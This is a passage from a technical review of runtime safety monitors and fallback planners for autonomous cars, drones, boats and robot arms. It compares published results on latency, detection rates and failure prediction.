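| **Restored weight** | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

NF4, the 4-bit format in the observer's tests, spaces its 16 values unevenly to suit the usual spread of weights, but it still rounds each weight to the nearest one. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, a large saving for a vehicle's computer. Each rounding error is small, but the errors pass through many layers and can change the final answer.

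Using fewer bits can make a model slower. The 8-bit version took 0.787 seconds, compared with 0.485 for the 16-bit version. Runwal and colleagues explain that the graphics card multiplies 16-bit numbers at close to its top speed. The 8-bit version has to rescale numbers for every token and then convert the results back, and with inputs this short the extra work outweighs the savings.

### Higher accuracy, hardly any hazards detected

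Runwal and colleagues tested the three versions on 224 practice clips for the British hazard perception test, which learner drivers have to pass. The model received five frames covering five seconds for each verdict. The published counts cover 246 verdicts, 66 of them on scenes with a hazard. The false positive rates and the last row are calculated from those counts.

| Version | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Time |
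|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 77.3% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit | 75.8% | 38.2% | 45.0% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 0.787 s |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 68.7% | 50.3% | 0.436 s |
| Always "normal" | 0% | – | 0% | 73.2% | 50.0% | – |

The 4-bit version had the highest accuracy of the three but detected only 7 of the 66 hazards. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been even more accurate. Accuracy counts hazards and normal scenes equally, so the 4-bit version scored higher than the 16-bit version by correctly accepting 66 more normal scenes, even though it missed 44 more hazards.

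The 4-bit version flagged 10.6% of the hazards and 10.0% of the normal scenes, a balanced accuracy of 50.3%, so its alarms carried almost no information. It saved only 0.05 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres.

Runwal and colleagues conclude that NF4, a 4-bit format, must not be used for video. Their evidence rules out the set-up they tested, but video may not be the cause of the failure. On still images, the 4-bit version did about as well as the 8-bit one when a long prompt made it reason in writing, but it raised hardly any alarms with a shorter prompt. The video test also left no room for written reasoning. The 4-bit model may therefore need written reasoning to compensate for its less precise weights. Running the video test with and without reasoning would settle the question, although the reasoning would use up the time that quantisation was supposed to save.

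The 16-bit version was not accurate enough either. It missed almost a quarter of the hazards, more than the team's target allowed, and flagged nearly half of the normal scenes. At two checks per second, that would be about 56 false alarms per minute of normal driving. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. Waiting for three would add a second, in which the car would travel 14 metres, on top of the 7 metres it covers during the model's half-second calculation.

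### Teaching a small classifier what a VLM would answer

Another approach uses the VLM only during training. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a VLM to label simulated drives, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. On the road, the classifier runs without the VLM and produces ten labels a second.

The system has three parts:

1. **Labels.** The VLM judges every tenth frame, using images from four cameras, the car's motion and its own previous verdict. The next nine frames receive the same label.
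2. **A world model.** This network compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how that list will change as the car moves.
3. **The classifier.** It gives each list a score, which is positive for safe and negative for unsafe.

To anticipate danger, the system lets the world model predict the next 50 steps, or five seconds, and adds up the scores:

V = Σ γᵏ g(z_k), for k = 0 to 50.

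Here z_k is the predicted list after k steps, g is the classifier's score, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later steps less weight. A negative V is a warning.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system in CARLA on three rules: yield to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, follow the temporary lanes through roadworks, and stop for a school bus. Each rule had two versions, making six scenarios. The classifier had plenty of training clips for the first version but only ten for the second, which looked different and took place elsewhere. The comparison model was GPT-5-mini, running on a remote server.

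| Measure | LSRE | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, well-covered versions | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Recall, well-covered versions | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy, versions with ten training clips | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Recall, versions with ten training clips | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Average warning before the event | 2.5 s | about 0.25 s |
| Median time per verdict | 0.009 s | 2.9 s |

(The paper prints an average warning of 0.05 seconds for GPT-5-mini, but its figures for the three rules average 0.25.)

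The small classifier came fairly close to the large model in accuracy and was about 300 times faster. On the well-covered versions, its errors were mostly false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the safe frames, compared with about 1% for GPT-5-mini. Some of the classifier's false alarms may have been early warnings, since frames just before an event counted as safe.

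GPT-5-mini's warning time appears to be based on the frame it flagged and to leave out the wait for its answer. With a 2.9-second delay, its average warning would have reached the car more than two seconds after the event began.

LSRE may warn so early partly because of how it was tested. The roadworks clips lasted ten seconds and contained on average about 3.8 seconds of safe driving, and LSRE warned 3.3 seconds before the event. If both figures come from the same clips, it must have raised the alarm near the start of most of them. In one school-bus example, the warning came while the car was turning into the street where the bus had stopped. A side camera may already have shown the bus, or the system may have learned to associate this kind of turn with a stopped bus.

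In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the system wrongly flagged 8.3% of the frames. A filter with two thresholds, one for switching the alarm on and a stricter one for switching it off, reduced this to 1.0%, which is still about six frames a minute.

The greater loss is breadth, because LSRE's classifier learned from examples of only three rules. A VLM can in principle recognise traffic lights on a truck without training on such scenes, but the classifier's training did not prepare it for that or for a police officer's hand signals. The versions with ten training clips tested whether it recognised a familiar rule in new surroundings, and even then its accuracy on roadworks fell from 90% to 73%. Engineers can have the VLM label clips for further rules, but only for rules they have thought of. The classifier can also learn the VLM's mistakes.

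### When the driving model does its own reasoning

Alpamayo-R1 avoids the delay of a separate monitor by using the same model to reason and drive. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and text and produces actions, in this case a path for the next six seconds. It takes 99 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

Without the written reasoning, the model would take only 29 ms. NVIDIA reports some benefit from the extra time. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 17% of cases without reasoning and 11% with it. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error.

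NVIDIA also drove a test car with the model, but the 99 ms figure comes from a workstation card. NVIDIA tested the released version, which has about 10 billion parameters, on an H100, a data-centre chip, according to the model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models as teacher models that run in the cloud and that developers can use to train smaller models for the car.

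NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) presents a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 ms from camera image to path on the company's in-car computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The model saves time by writing out its reasoning only when needed. This could be a weakness with semantic anomalies, because a scene made of familiar parts may look too routine to need any reasoning.

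### A driver that checks itself

The main disadvantage of this design is that the driver and the checker can make the same mistake. If the model takes a stop sign on a billboard for a real one, it may write that it is stopping for a stop sign and then stop, so its explanation matches its action even though both are wrong.

The explanation may also have little to do with the action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared a model's stated direction, left or right, with the side on which its planned path ended. The two matched in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo-R1 and in 71 of 155 for its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Both rates are slightly below half, about what random guessing would give. The paths of another driving model, AutoVLA, matched its statements much more closely.

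*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by making the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 increasingly random. Even when the text was nonsense, the planned paths remained largely sensible, probably because the models relied on the images. A person or program reading the text therefore could not reliably tell what the car was about to do.

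Training can strengthen or weaken the link between a model's explanation and the path it plans. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, the quality score for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85, while the quality score stayed at 4.5. A designer who looked only at the quality score would not have noticed the difference.

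A separate program can also check during driving whether the text and the path agree, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes. It could catch a mismatch, such as text that describes a left turn when the car steers right, but not the billboard error, because there the text and the path agree.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states that the company's own safety system adds a second layer of "independent safety checks" to the Alpamayo driving model. How independent a check is depends on what it shares with the driving model. The semantic observer runs on Cosmos-Reason1, and Alpamayo-R1 was built on a model from the same family. If the observer monitored Alpamayo-R1, the two would be separate programs but might still misread the same billboard.

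## What can the robot do while it waits for the answer?

A robot that keeps moving while a slow model works may pass the last point from which it could retreat. If it stops at every alarm, it will stop for many harmless things, and stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous. AESOP, the two-stage monitor with the fast embedding detector, includes a planner that keeps the robot on a path from which several retreats are still possible until the slower LLM chooses one or lets the robot continue.

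### One normal plan and several retreats

The planner uses model predictive control, a standard method in robotics. At every step, it predicts how the robot would respond to different commands and looks for the sequence that brings the robot closest to its goal over the next T steps without breaking limits such as a maximum speed. The robot carries out only the first command, and the planner then plans again from the new position.

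In Sinha and colleagues' version, the program calculates several plans at once. One leads to the normal goal, and each of the others is a retreat to a recovery region that engineers have chosen in advance, such as a spare landing site. The robot must be able to stay in this region indefinitely without breaking its limits, as a drone can once it has landed in a field.

Two constraints connect the plans. Let u⁰ₖ be the command k steps from now in the normal plan, and uⁱₖ the command at the same moment in the retreat to region i:

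u⁰₀ = uⁱ₀ for every retreat i

uⁱₖ = uʲₖ for every pair of retreats i and j, and for k = 0, …, K − 1

Under the first constraint, all the plans begin with the same command, so the robot can move towards its goal without giving up any of the retreats. Under the second, the retreats follow one common path for K steps before they branch. K is the longest time the LLM may need to answer, so the robot can follow the common path while it waits and still be able to reach any of the regions when the answer arrives.

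In the team's drone simulation, a step lasted 0.1 seconds, the plans covered 4 seconds, and K was 1.5 seconds. The algorithm worked as follows:

1. In normal flight, the program finds a set of recovery regions for which it can meet both constraints, and the drone carries out the first command.
2. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the program sends a description of the scene to the LLM. The regions in the current set become the LLM's options.
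3. While the LLM works, the program keeps replanning, but both time limits count down. After half a second, the retreats have to share a path for only 1 more second and must end within 3.5 seconds.
4. If the LLM considers the anomaly harmless, the drone returns to normal flight. If it chooses a region, the program drops the other plans and the drone flies there.

The drone can still make some progress towards its goal while it waits, but it usually slows down because flying at full speed would put some of the regions out of reach.

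### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove three things about this algorithm. The robot always stays within its physical limits, it always has at least one retreat available, and it reaches the region chosen by the LLM at most T + 1 steps after the alarm. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- At the start, the program can find a valid plan for at least one recovery region.
- The LLM always answers within K steps.
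- The robot can stay in each recovery region indefinitely.
- The robot moves exactly as the program predicts.

The main idea of the proof is that a valid retreat at one step ensures a valid retreat at the next. After the robot carries out the first command of its retreat plan, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the program can add one more step in which the robot stays in the region. The same argument applies at each later step, so a robot that starts with a valid retreat has one for the whole flight.

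For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only one retreat in normal flight. Two retreats that share their next 15 steps will share only 14 after the robot takes the first, but the program again requires 15. It may find a new pair that shares 15, or it may have to drop one of the regions. After an alarm, the required number falls by one at every step, so all the retreats the robot had when the alarm was raised remain available.

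The theorem does not guarantee that the detector will catch the anomaly, that the LLM will choose correctly, or that the robot is safe while it waits. Even GPT-4 missed some of the dangers in the air-taxi test. The planner avoids only the obstacles and limits it has been given. It doesn't have the location of a newly discovered fire, so the common path could lead past it.

### Five hundred simulated emergencies

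Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared 1 to 4 seconds after the start. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction and had four possible landing zones: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. They compared AESOP with two planners that used the same LLM but ignored the time it took to answer.

| Planner | Before the answer | Reached the region chosen by the LLM |
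|---|---|---|
| Simple planner | Flies towards the goal and prepares no retreat | 15% |
| Earlier fallback planner | Keeps retreats ready but continues towards the goal | 23% |
| AESOP | Stays on a path common to several retreats | 100% |

The second planner's failures show why having a retreat ready at every moment is not enough. In one flight, the drone could reach the grassy fields when the alarm sounded, but after it flew on for 1.5 seconds, its available retreats led to the rooftop and the car park. The LLM chose a field based on the earlier situation, and the drone crash-landed on unsafe ground on the way there.

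AESOP's score of 100% is not very surprising, because the simulation met the theorem's assumptions. The result confirms that the program works as intended, and the other planners' low scores show how much the delay matters. But the test measured only whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the region was a good choice. The simulated drone also received its observations as text, so the test did not include errors in recognising objects.

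### Flights with a real drone

The team also flew a real drone, which had to land on a red box. Its two retreats were to land on a blue box or to hover in a holding zone. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the decisions, and the team tested four situations:

- With the red box free, the drone landed normally among the clutter on the ground.
- With another drone on the red box, it landed on the blue one.
- With drones on both boxes, it flew to the holding zone.
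- With an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down, waited for the LLM's verdict and then sped up again to land on the red box.

The keyboard flight shows the benefit of the second stage, since the false alarm delayed the drone by a few seconds but did not end the task. The flights with other drones are also a good test of context. The detector's stored scenes included drones on the ground, so the monitor had to distinguish those from a drone on the landing box.

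These flights show that the system can run on a real machine, but there were too few to estimate a success rate. They also show that the fourth assumption holds only approximately. The drone made a small jump upwards as it came in over the blue box. The planner's model left out the extra lift near a surface, and the cameras tracking the drone's position had a blind spot there.

### What a longer wait costs

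The simulation assumed that the LLM would answer within 1.5 seconds, a figure taken from another team's experience with GPT-4. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models as they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated success rate therefore does not apply to either model at those speeds.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the effect. When the common path ends, the robot is at a single point and has T − K seconds left to reach whichever region the LLM has chosen. At a top speed of v, each region must be within v × (T − K) of that point. Two regions can therefore both remain available only if the distance between them is at most

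D = 2 × v × (T − K).

This ignores the size of the regions and the time the robot needs to change speed.

| Set-up | Top speed | Plan length T | Longest wait K | Greatest distance between regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.5 m/s | 4 s | 1.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Simulation with GPT-3.5 Turbo's average delay | 1.5 m/s | 4 s | 3.1 s | 2.7 m |
| Real drone | 1 m/s | 10 s | 4.3 s | 11.4 m |
| Real drone with GPT-4's average delay | 1 m/s | 10 s | 18.9 s | None, because the wait exceeds the plan |

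The simulated fields were about 5 metres from the rooftop and car park. The drone could keep both a field and the rooftop open during a 1.5-second wait but not during a 3.1-second wait, when the LLM would have had fewer options. This restriction also applies in normal flight, because the program prepares for an alarm at every step.

Engineers can compensate for a longer wait by planning further ahead, as the team did for the real drone. But if the wait were 18.9 seconds, the plans would have to cover 24.6 seconds to leave that drone the same 5.7 seconds for its retreat. The drone could then take up to 24.6 seconds to reach safety, and predictions that far ahead are less reliable.

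How much the delay matters also depends on the vehicle. A drone that can hover loses mainly time and battery charge. A car on a motorway cannot stop in its lane to wait. At 100 km/h it travels about 120 metres in 4.3 seconds, and it can no longer use any exit or lay-by it has passed.

About one answer in twenty would take longer than the real drone's 4.3-second limit, and the theorem would then not apply. None did during the flights. Sinha and colleagues leave it to future work to decide what the robot should do when an answer is late. An obvious rule would be to retreat to one default region if no answer arrives in time.

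Delays may also do the most harm in unfamiliar scenes, which are the scenes that trigger the slow model. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) examined delays in a model that controls a robot directly. In 4,000 pairs of simulated runs, a delay that was almost harmless from the camera position used in training became a major cause of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint changed. The evidence covers only one control model and one set of tasks.

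### Moving on with old advice

A robot can also keep moving and use the late answer as a hint. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, developed this approach for wheeled robots on pavements. A fast planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second and gives each a score. Meanwhile, a VLM looks at a slightly older image with numbered paths drawn on it and picks one. When its answer arrives, the current paths that most resemble its choice gain an advantage:

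new score = planner's score + λ × e^(−a/τ) × similarity.

Here λ sets the VLM's influence, a is the age of the image it processed, and τ controls how quickly that influence fades. With τ = 4 seconds, the VLM's output has 61% of its original weight when the image is 2 seconds old and 14% when it is 8 seconds old.

In simulation, the robot succeeded in more than 80% of runs with delays of up to 5 seconds. When it instead followed the VLM's last choice until the next one arrived, its success rate collapsed at delays above 2 seconds. The team deliberately impaired the planner to isolate the effect of the delay, so the 80% is not an estimate of how the robot would do on a street.

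Not every model can answer within five seconds. On difficult recorded scenes, Gemini 3 Flash chose the paths closest to those of human drivers, but it took a median of 8.1 seconds to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did almost as well in 1.7 seconds.

Letting the model's advice fade works for a preference such as staying on the pavement, but less well for a safety warning, because a fire does not become less dangerous while the model is running. If no answer arrives, Peng and colleagues' robot follows its ordinary planner, which may be the component that processed the scene incorrectly.

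### Finding a landing place before the alarm

AESOP's recovery regions are fixed in advance, and an engineer cannot list every safe roof in a city. A model can also send a drone to a retreat that sounds sensible but is dangerous at the time, such as a car park full of people. FORTRESS, which Ganai and colleagues built around a list of predicted dangers, therefore looks for retreats during normal operation, when it has time to search.

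The engineers describe in general terms where the robot could retreat, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". A VLM called Molmo receives the camera image and marks points that fit the description. The system uses a depth camera to convert these points into 3D positions, which it stores. The system also prepares its list of dangers and their embedding thresholds in advance.

After an alarm, the system describes what is near each place on a possible route and gives the place a danger score:

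θₕ(x) = Δₕ − dₕ(x).

Here dₕ(x) is the distance between the embedding of place x's description and that of danger h, and Δₕ is the threshold. A positive score means the place is too close in meaning to the danger and the robot must keep out. The planner looks for the path whose worst score, over all its points and all the dangers, is as low as possible.

In practice, it uses a standard search method that grows a tree of short path segments outwards from the robot. It discards any segment that enters a forbidden area and stops when a branch reaches the stored point it is aiming for. If it finds no safe path to that point, it tries the next.

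This division moves nearly all of the slow work to before the alarm. Ganai and colleagues measured these average times on a drone:

| Step | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo marks landing points | In advance | 5.8 s |
| A model lists possible dangers | In advance | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| The system sets the thresholds | In advance | 3.9–5.4 s |
| The system checks for dangers | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
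| The planner finds a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

Many drones can wait the remaining 1.3 seconds, but a fast vehicle would still need something like AESOP's common path during that time. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and its prepared landing points do not help determine whether the alarm was justified.

### Roofs with people, fire engines and gardens

Ganai and colleagues tested FORTRESS in the CARLA simulator, where it had to land a drone on a building after they had placed people, vehicles and traffic cones on some of the roofs. It found and carried out a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, they report, every roof had something unsafe on it.

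FORTRESS was compared with two simpler ways of planning the retreat. One, based on AESOP, avoided collisions but ignored what the objects were, and some of its paths led close to a fire engine or a rooftop party. The other kept 4 metres away from every object it detected, harmless or not, and often found no path. Both used Molmo's landing points and the same search method as FORTRESS, so the comparison isolates the effect of judging which objects are dangerous. The comparison did not test AESOP's method of covering the LLM's delay.

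In a single demonstration, the team then flew a real drone among five model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape on its roof, and one had cars parked on top. The fourth had an empty roof, and the fifth had a roof garden, where the drone landed.

Molmo sometimes marks unsafe points, such as points next to people, and a roof that was empty when the system stored it may be occupied later. The check after the alarm can catch both problems if the object detector recognises what is there. In another simulated example, a skydiver and a box fell towards the planned landing point, and the system switched to a building instead.

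FORTRESS comes with a theorem too. It guarantees a safe path if the robot never strays more than a distance η from its plan, the planner widens every forbidden area by a margin η′ larger than η, and the path segments are short enough to not cut across a corner of such an area. If the forbidden area has a radius of l, the segments must be shorter than

2 × √[(η′ − η)² + 2(l + η)(η′ − η)].

The limit on segment length is about 1.8 metres for a 4-metre radius and invented values of 0.1 metres for η and 0.2 metres for η′. A second condition, which ensures that the robot does not miss its target, can require shorter segments. The simulation used half-metre segments. The theorem covers only dangers that the system has recognised. It models them as stationary circles or spheres of fixed size, which does not fit a spreading fire.

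### A boat that waits for its operator

A ship may face a second delay, because a person on shore also needs time to take over. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments suggesting that this takes more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. Their system, Semantic Lookout, chooses one cautious manoeuvre for the time between the alarm and the takeover.

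The design is based on a draft safety code for autonomous ships. The draft required such a ship to enter a prepared fallback state when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, to notify the operator and to let a person take control at any time. It also prohibited changes to the voyage plan without approval. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has since adopted a final version for cargo ships, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*. The final code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

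Semantic Lookout works from a single camera image. A program marks the water, draws short straight paths ahead of the boat and removes any that leave the water or come too close to its edge in the image. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and numbers them. The VLM receives the image with these paths drawn on it, names the hazard, explains what the hazard implies, and chooses either a path or staying in place. If its answer is too late or unreadable, the boat stays in place.

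The boat follows the chosen path at one knot, about half a metre per second. The operator's joystick immediately takes effect at half strength, then builds to full as the automatic steering fades out.

### Forty harbour scenes

The team tested 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 40 images from a harbour. Ten images showed the flag that warns of divers below, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". An image-editing model added the fires and signs.

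Understanding the scene was the easier part. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 out of 1 for naming the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 also graded the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models even though the answers were graded without the models' names.

To judge the models' choice of path, at least 11 people per scene marked every path they found acceptable and the one they thought best. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the raters agreed, and a scene could have up to three best paths. Each model chose three times, and the majority choice counted.

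| Method | Chose an acceptable path | Chose a best path | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.68 | 0.48 | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 6.7 s |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.43 | 5.8 s |
| Always stay in place | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard (right) | 0.50 | 0.13 | – |

The best model chose an acceptable path in 27 scenes, compared with 20 for the better of the two fixed rules. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.52 to 0.80 for the model, 0.35 to 0.65 for the rule). Picking the best of 21 combinations on the same scenes also tends to exaggerate its lead. In about a third of the scenes, even this model made a choice that the raters did not accept.

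Small, inconspicuous signals caused most of the poor descriptions. About 64% of the answers about diver flags were in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 1% of answers about fires. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy.

For the ten fire scenes, the team also calculated how each choice would change the boat's distance from the flames. After a minute, GPT-5's paths had increased the distance by 3.5 metres on average, while keeping course had reduced it by 4.3 metres. More than half of GPT-5's total gain came from one scene, where the distance grew by 19.5 metres. In many of the other scenes, staying in place would have done about as well.

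Christensen and colleagues ran the system five times on a real boat in a harbour, with a diver flag as the hazard. They raised the alarm by hand. GPT-5 took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the boat began to follow it, and an operator on shore took over and steered to the dock. The tests were designed so that the boat started from rest, so the delay mattered little. A ship already moving at 10 knots would cover about 150 metres in that time. The team recommends using models that answer in under 10 seconds and repeating the checks as the scene changes.

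### How much the model may decide

AESOP, FORTRESS and Semantic Lookout give the large model different decisions to make:

| System | The model decides | Limits on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Whether to retreat, and to which prepared region | Engineers choose the regions, and the planner keeps them within reach |
| FORTRESS | Which places could serve as retreats, and which kinds of danger to avoid | A separate monitor triggers the retreat, and a planner checks each path for danger |
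| Semantic Lookout | Which of up to 15 paths to follow, or whether to stay in place | A program selects the paths, and an operator can take over |

The most serious mistake in AESOP is wrongly deciding to continue, because the robot then returns to its normal plan while the hazard is still there. In FORTRESS, a badly chosen landing point does less harm as long as the later check detects the problem, but the check may miss a danger that the model left off its list. Semantic Lookout can choose only paths over open water, which protects the boat from running into a quay but does not protect a diver, because the program that selects the paths cannot distinguish the water above a diver from any other water.

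A designer could combine these approaches by letting a VLM find landing places and using AESOP's planner to keep them within reach. AESOP's theorem would then hold only if the robot could stay in each new place. Engineers can verify this in advance for a field they have chosen, but the robot would have to verify it in flight for a roof that a VLM has just found.

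## Does a warning mean that the robot is about to fail?

A retreat makes sense only if the robot would otherwise have failed. In the 2023 driving experiment, failure was almost certain without one, because the car followed hand-written rules and stopped for any sign or light it detected. Many robots instead run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, and nobody can predict what will confuse it. Elhafsi and colleagues also tested their monitor on such a robot. Their counts show that its warnings were almost no help in predicting which attempts would fail.

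### Blocks, bowls and a purple spatula

A simulated robot arm had to put two blocks of one colour into bowls of another. CLIPort, a policy that had learned many tabletop tasks by imitating demonstrations, controlled the arm. The arm made 250 attempts with only the blocks and bowls on the table and 250 with an extra object that resembled neither, such as a honey dipper. In another 250, the extra object resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. An attempt succeeded if every block ended up in a bowl.

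The LLM, text-davinci-003, received a correct list of the objects from the simulator. It described the shape and colour of each one, compared it with the blocks and bowls, and decided whether the arm might confuse them. It gave one verdict per attempt and never observed what the arm did. The table shows how often people, the LLM and an autoencoder flagged the extra object:

| Extra object | People | LLM | Autoencoder |
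|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | 100% | 86% | 51% |
| Neutral | 0% | 16% | 24% |

The LLM came much closer to human judgement than the autoencoder did. Some of its disagreements with people came from the wording of the descriptions. For example, it raised no warning about a light brown fedora beside an orange bowl, because the colours have different names even though they look alike.

### Flagged attempts did not fail more often

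Elhafsi and colleagues also published the number of attempts that succeeded and failed with each verdict. The failure rates below follow from those counts:

| Extra object | LLM's verdict | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | Flagged | 216 | 113 | 52% |
| Look-alike | Not flagged | 34 | 23 | 68% |
| Neutral | Flagged | 39 | 17 | 44% |
| Neutral | Not flagged | 211 | 97 | 46% |

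In both groups, the flagged attempts failed slightly less often than the others. The gap seems large for the look-alikes, but the LLM left only 34 of those attempts unflagged, and a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. The flags were no use as warnings of failure, but the counts don't show that a flag is a good sign either.

The LLM flagged 113 of the 136 failures with look-alikes (83%), but it also flagged 103 of the 114 successes (90%). This is probably partly because it was instructed to flag any similarity.

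Combining the two groups should improve the monitor's results, since they then also reflect its ability to tell look-alikes from neutral objects. Exactly half of the 500 attempts failed. The LLM flagged 52% of the failures and 50% of the successes.

Even a detector that matched human intuition perfectly would have done only a little better, and it would still have predicted this policy's failures poorly. It would have flagged every look-alike and no neutral object, catching 54% of the failures and wrongly flagging 46% of the successes. The autoencoder, which agreed with people far less, flagged 41% of the failures and 34% of the successes, so the gap between its two rates was about the same.

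CLIPort sometimes failed as expected, for example by mistaking the purple spatula for a block. But Elhafsi and colleagues also describe many erratic failures, in which the arm kept reaching for empty parts of the table. These happened even when the table held only blocks and bowls, and became more common with neutral objects. A detector cannot predict them from a list of objects. Overall, about 30% of attempts failed without an extra object, 46% with a neutral one and 54% with a look-alike, so most of the increase came from having any extra object on the table, whether or not it was a look-alike.

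### Sentinel: two detectors for two kinds of failure

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with Sentinel, a monitor that follows the robot's behaviour during the task. Sentinel runs two detectors in parallel. STAC uses a statistical check to detect erratic behaviour, and a VLM judges whether the task is progressing.

The robots in this study ran diffusion policies, which gradually turn random numbers into a plan of action, so the same image can lead to different plans. Each plan covered 16 actions. The robot carried out the first 4 or 8, then made a new plan that overlapped with the rest of the old one. STAC measures how much the policy's predictions for the overlapping actions changed.

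Some disagreement is harmless. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, one plan may go left and the next right purely by chance. STAC therefore draws 32 to 256 plans at each planning step and compares the whole sets:

η = D(P₀, P₁) + D(P₁, P₂) + … + D(Pₙ₋₁, Pₙ).

Here Pᵢ is the set of plans at planning step i, and D is a statistical distance between two sets over the actions they share. Adding up the distances lets STAC detect slight but persistent jitter as well as sudden changes. STAC raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below, so engineers can set it without examples of failure.

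Comparing whole sets of plans greatly reduced false alarms. In a simulated task in which two robot arms closed a box of unfamiliar size, STAC wrongly flagged 7% of the successful runs, while a simpler version that compared the plan in use with the most similar new one flagged 73%.

A robot can also fail without hesitating, for example by dropping a cloth short of the object it should cover. STAC has little to detect here, so Sentinel also gives a VLM the video so far, at about one frame per second, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model writes its own questions about the video, answers them and decides whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot usually needs help less urgently than one that is moving erratically.

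The video was essential. When GPT-4o received only the latest image of the box task, it flagged every successful run, because a single image could not show that the lids had gone from open to closed.

The table gives recall, then the false positive rate:

| Task | STAC | GPT-4o with video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box in simulation, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
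| Pushing a real chair under a table, 20 runs | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The VLM added little on the box task, where STAC already caught nearly every failure. It helped more in simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress. STAC alone caught 44% of the failures in those tests. Adding the VLM raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

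The choice of VLM mattered too. Sentinel used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth task, but on the box task that model wrongly flagged 65% of the successful runs, even when given video.

### The same warning can mean different things

Sentinel's published rates also show how likely a failure was after a warning. When the boxes were of familiar sizes, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. Sentinel caught all failures but also flagged 14% of the successes, so only about 41% of its warnings were correct. With unfamiliar boxes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, and Sentinel flagged 10% of those successes. About 94% of its warnings were then correct, mainly because failures were far more common.

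A warning also doesn't necessarily come before the failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) says that one of Sentinel's limits is that it detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. In the box task, which lasted at most 24 seconds, GPT-4o's warnings came after about 21 seconds on average. The team tested the detectors on recorded runs, so that figure appears to leave out the 14-second wait for GPT-4o's answer. STAC's warnings came after about 7 seconds with familiar boxes and 15 seconds with unfamiliar ones.

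### RC-NF: a model of normal motion

Two monitors from 2026 do without a VLM's judgement during the task. RC-NF, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *RC-NF*, learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the objects in its task normally move together. Its anomaly score is

s(x) = −log p(x | c),

where x is the recent movement of points on the objects, and c combines the task with the state of the arm. To estimate the probability p, RC-NF uses a normalizing flow, a reversible network that converts complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. An unusual movement has a low probability and therefore a high score.

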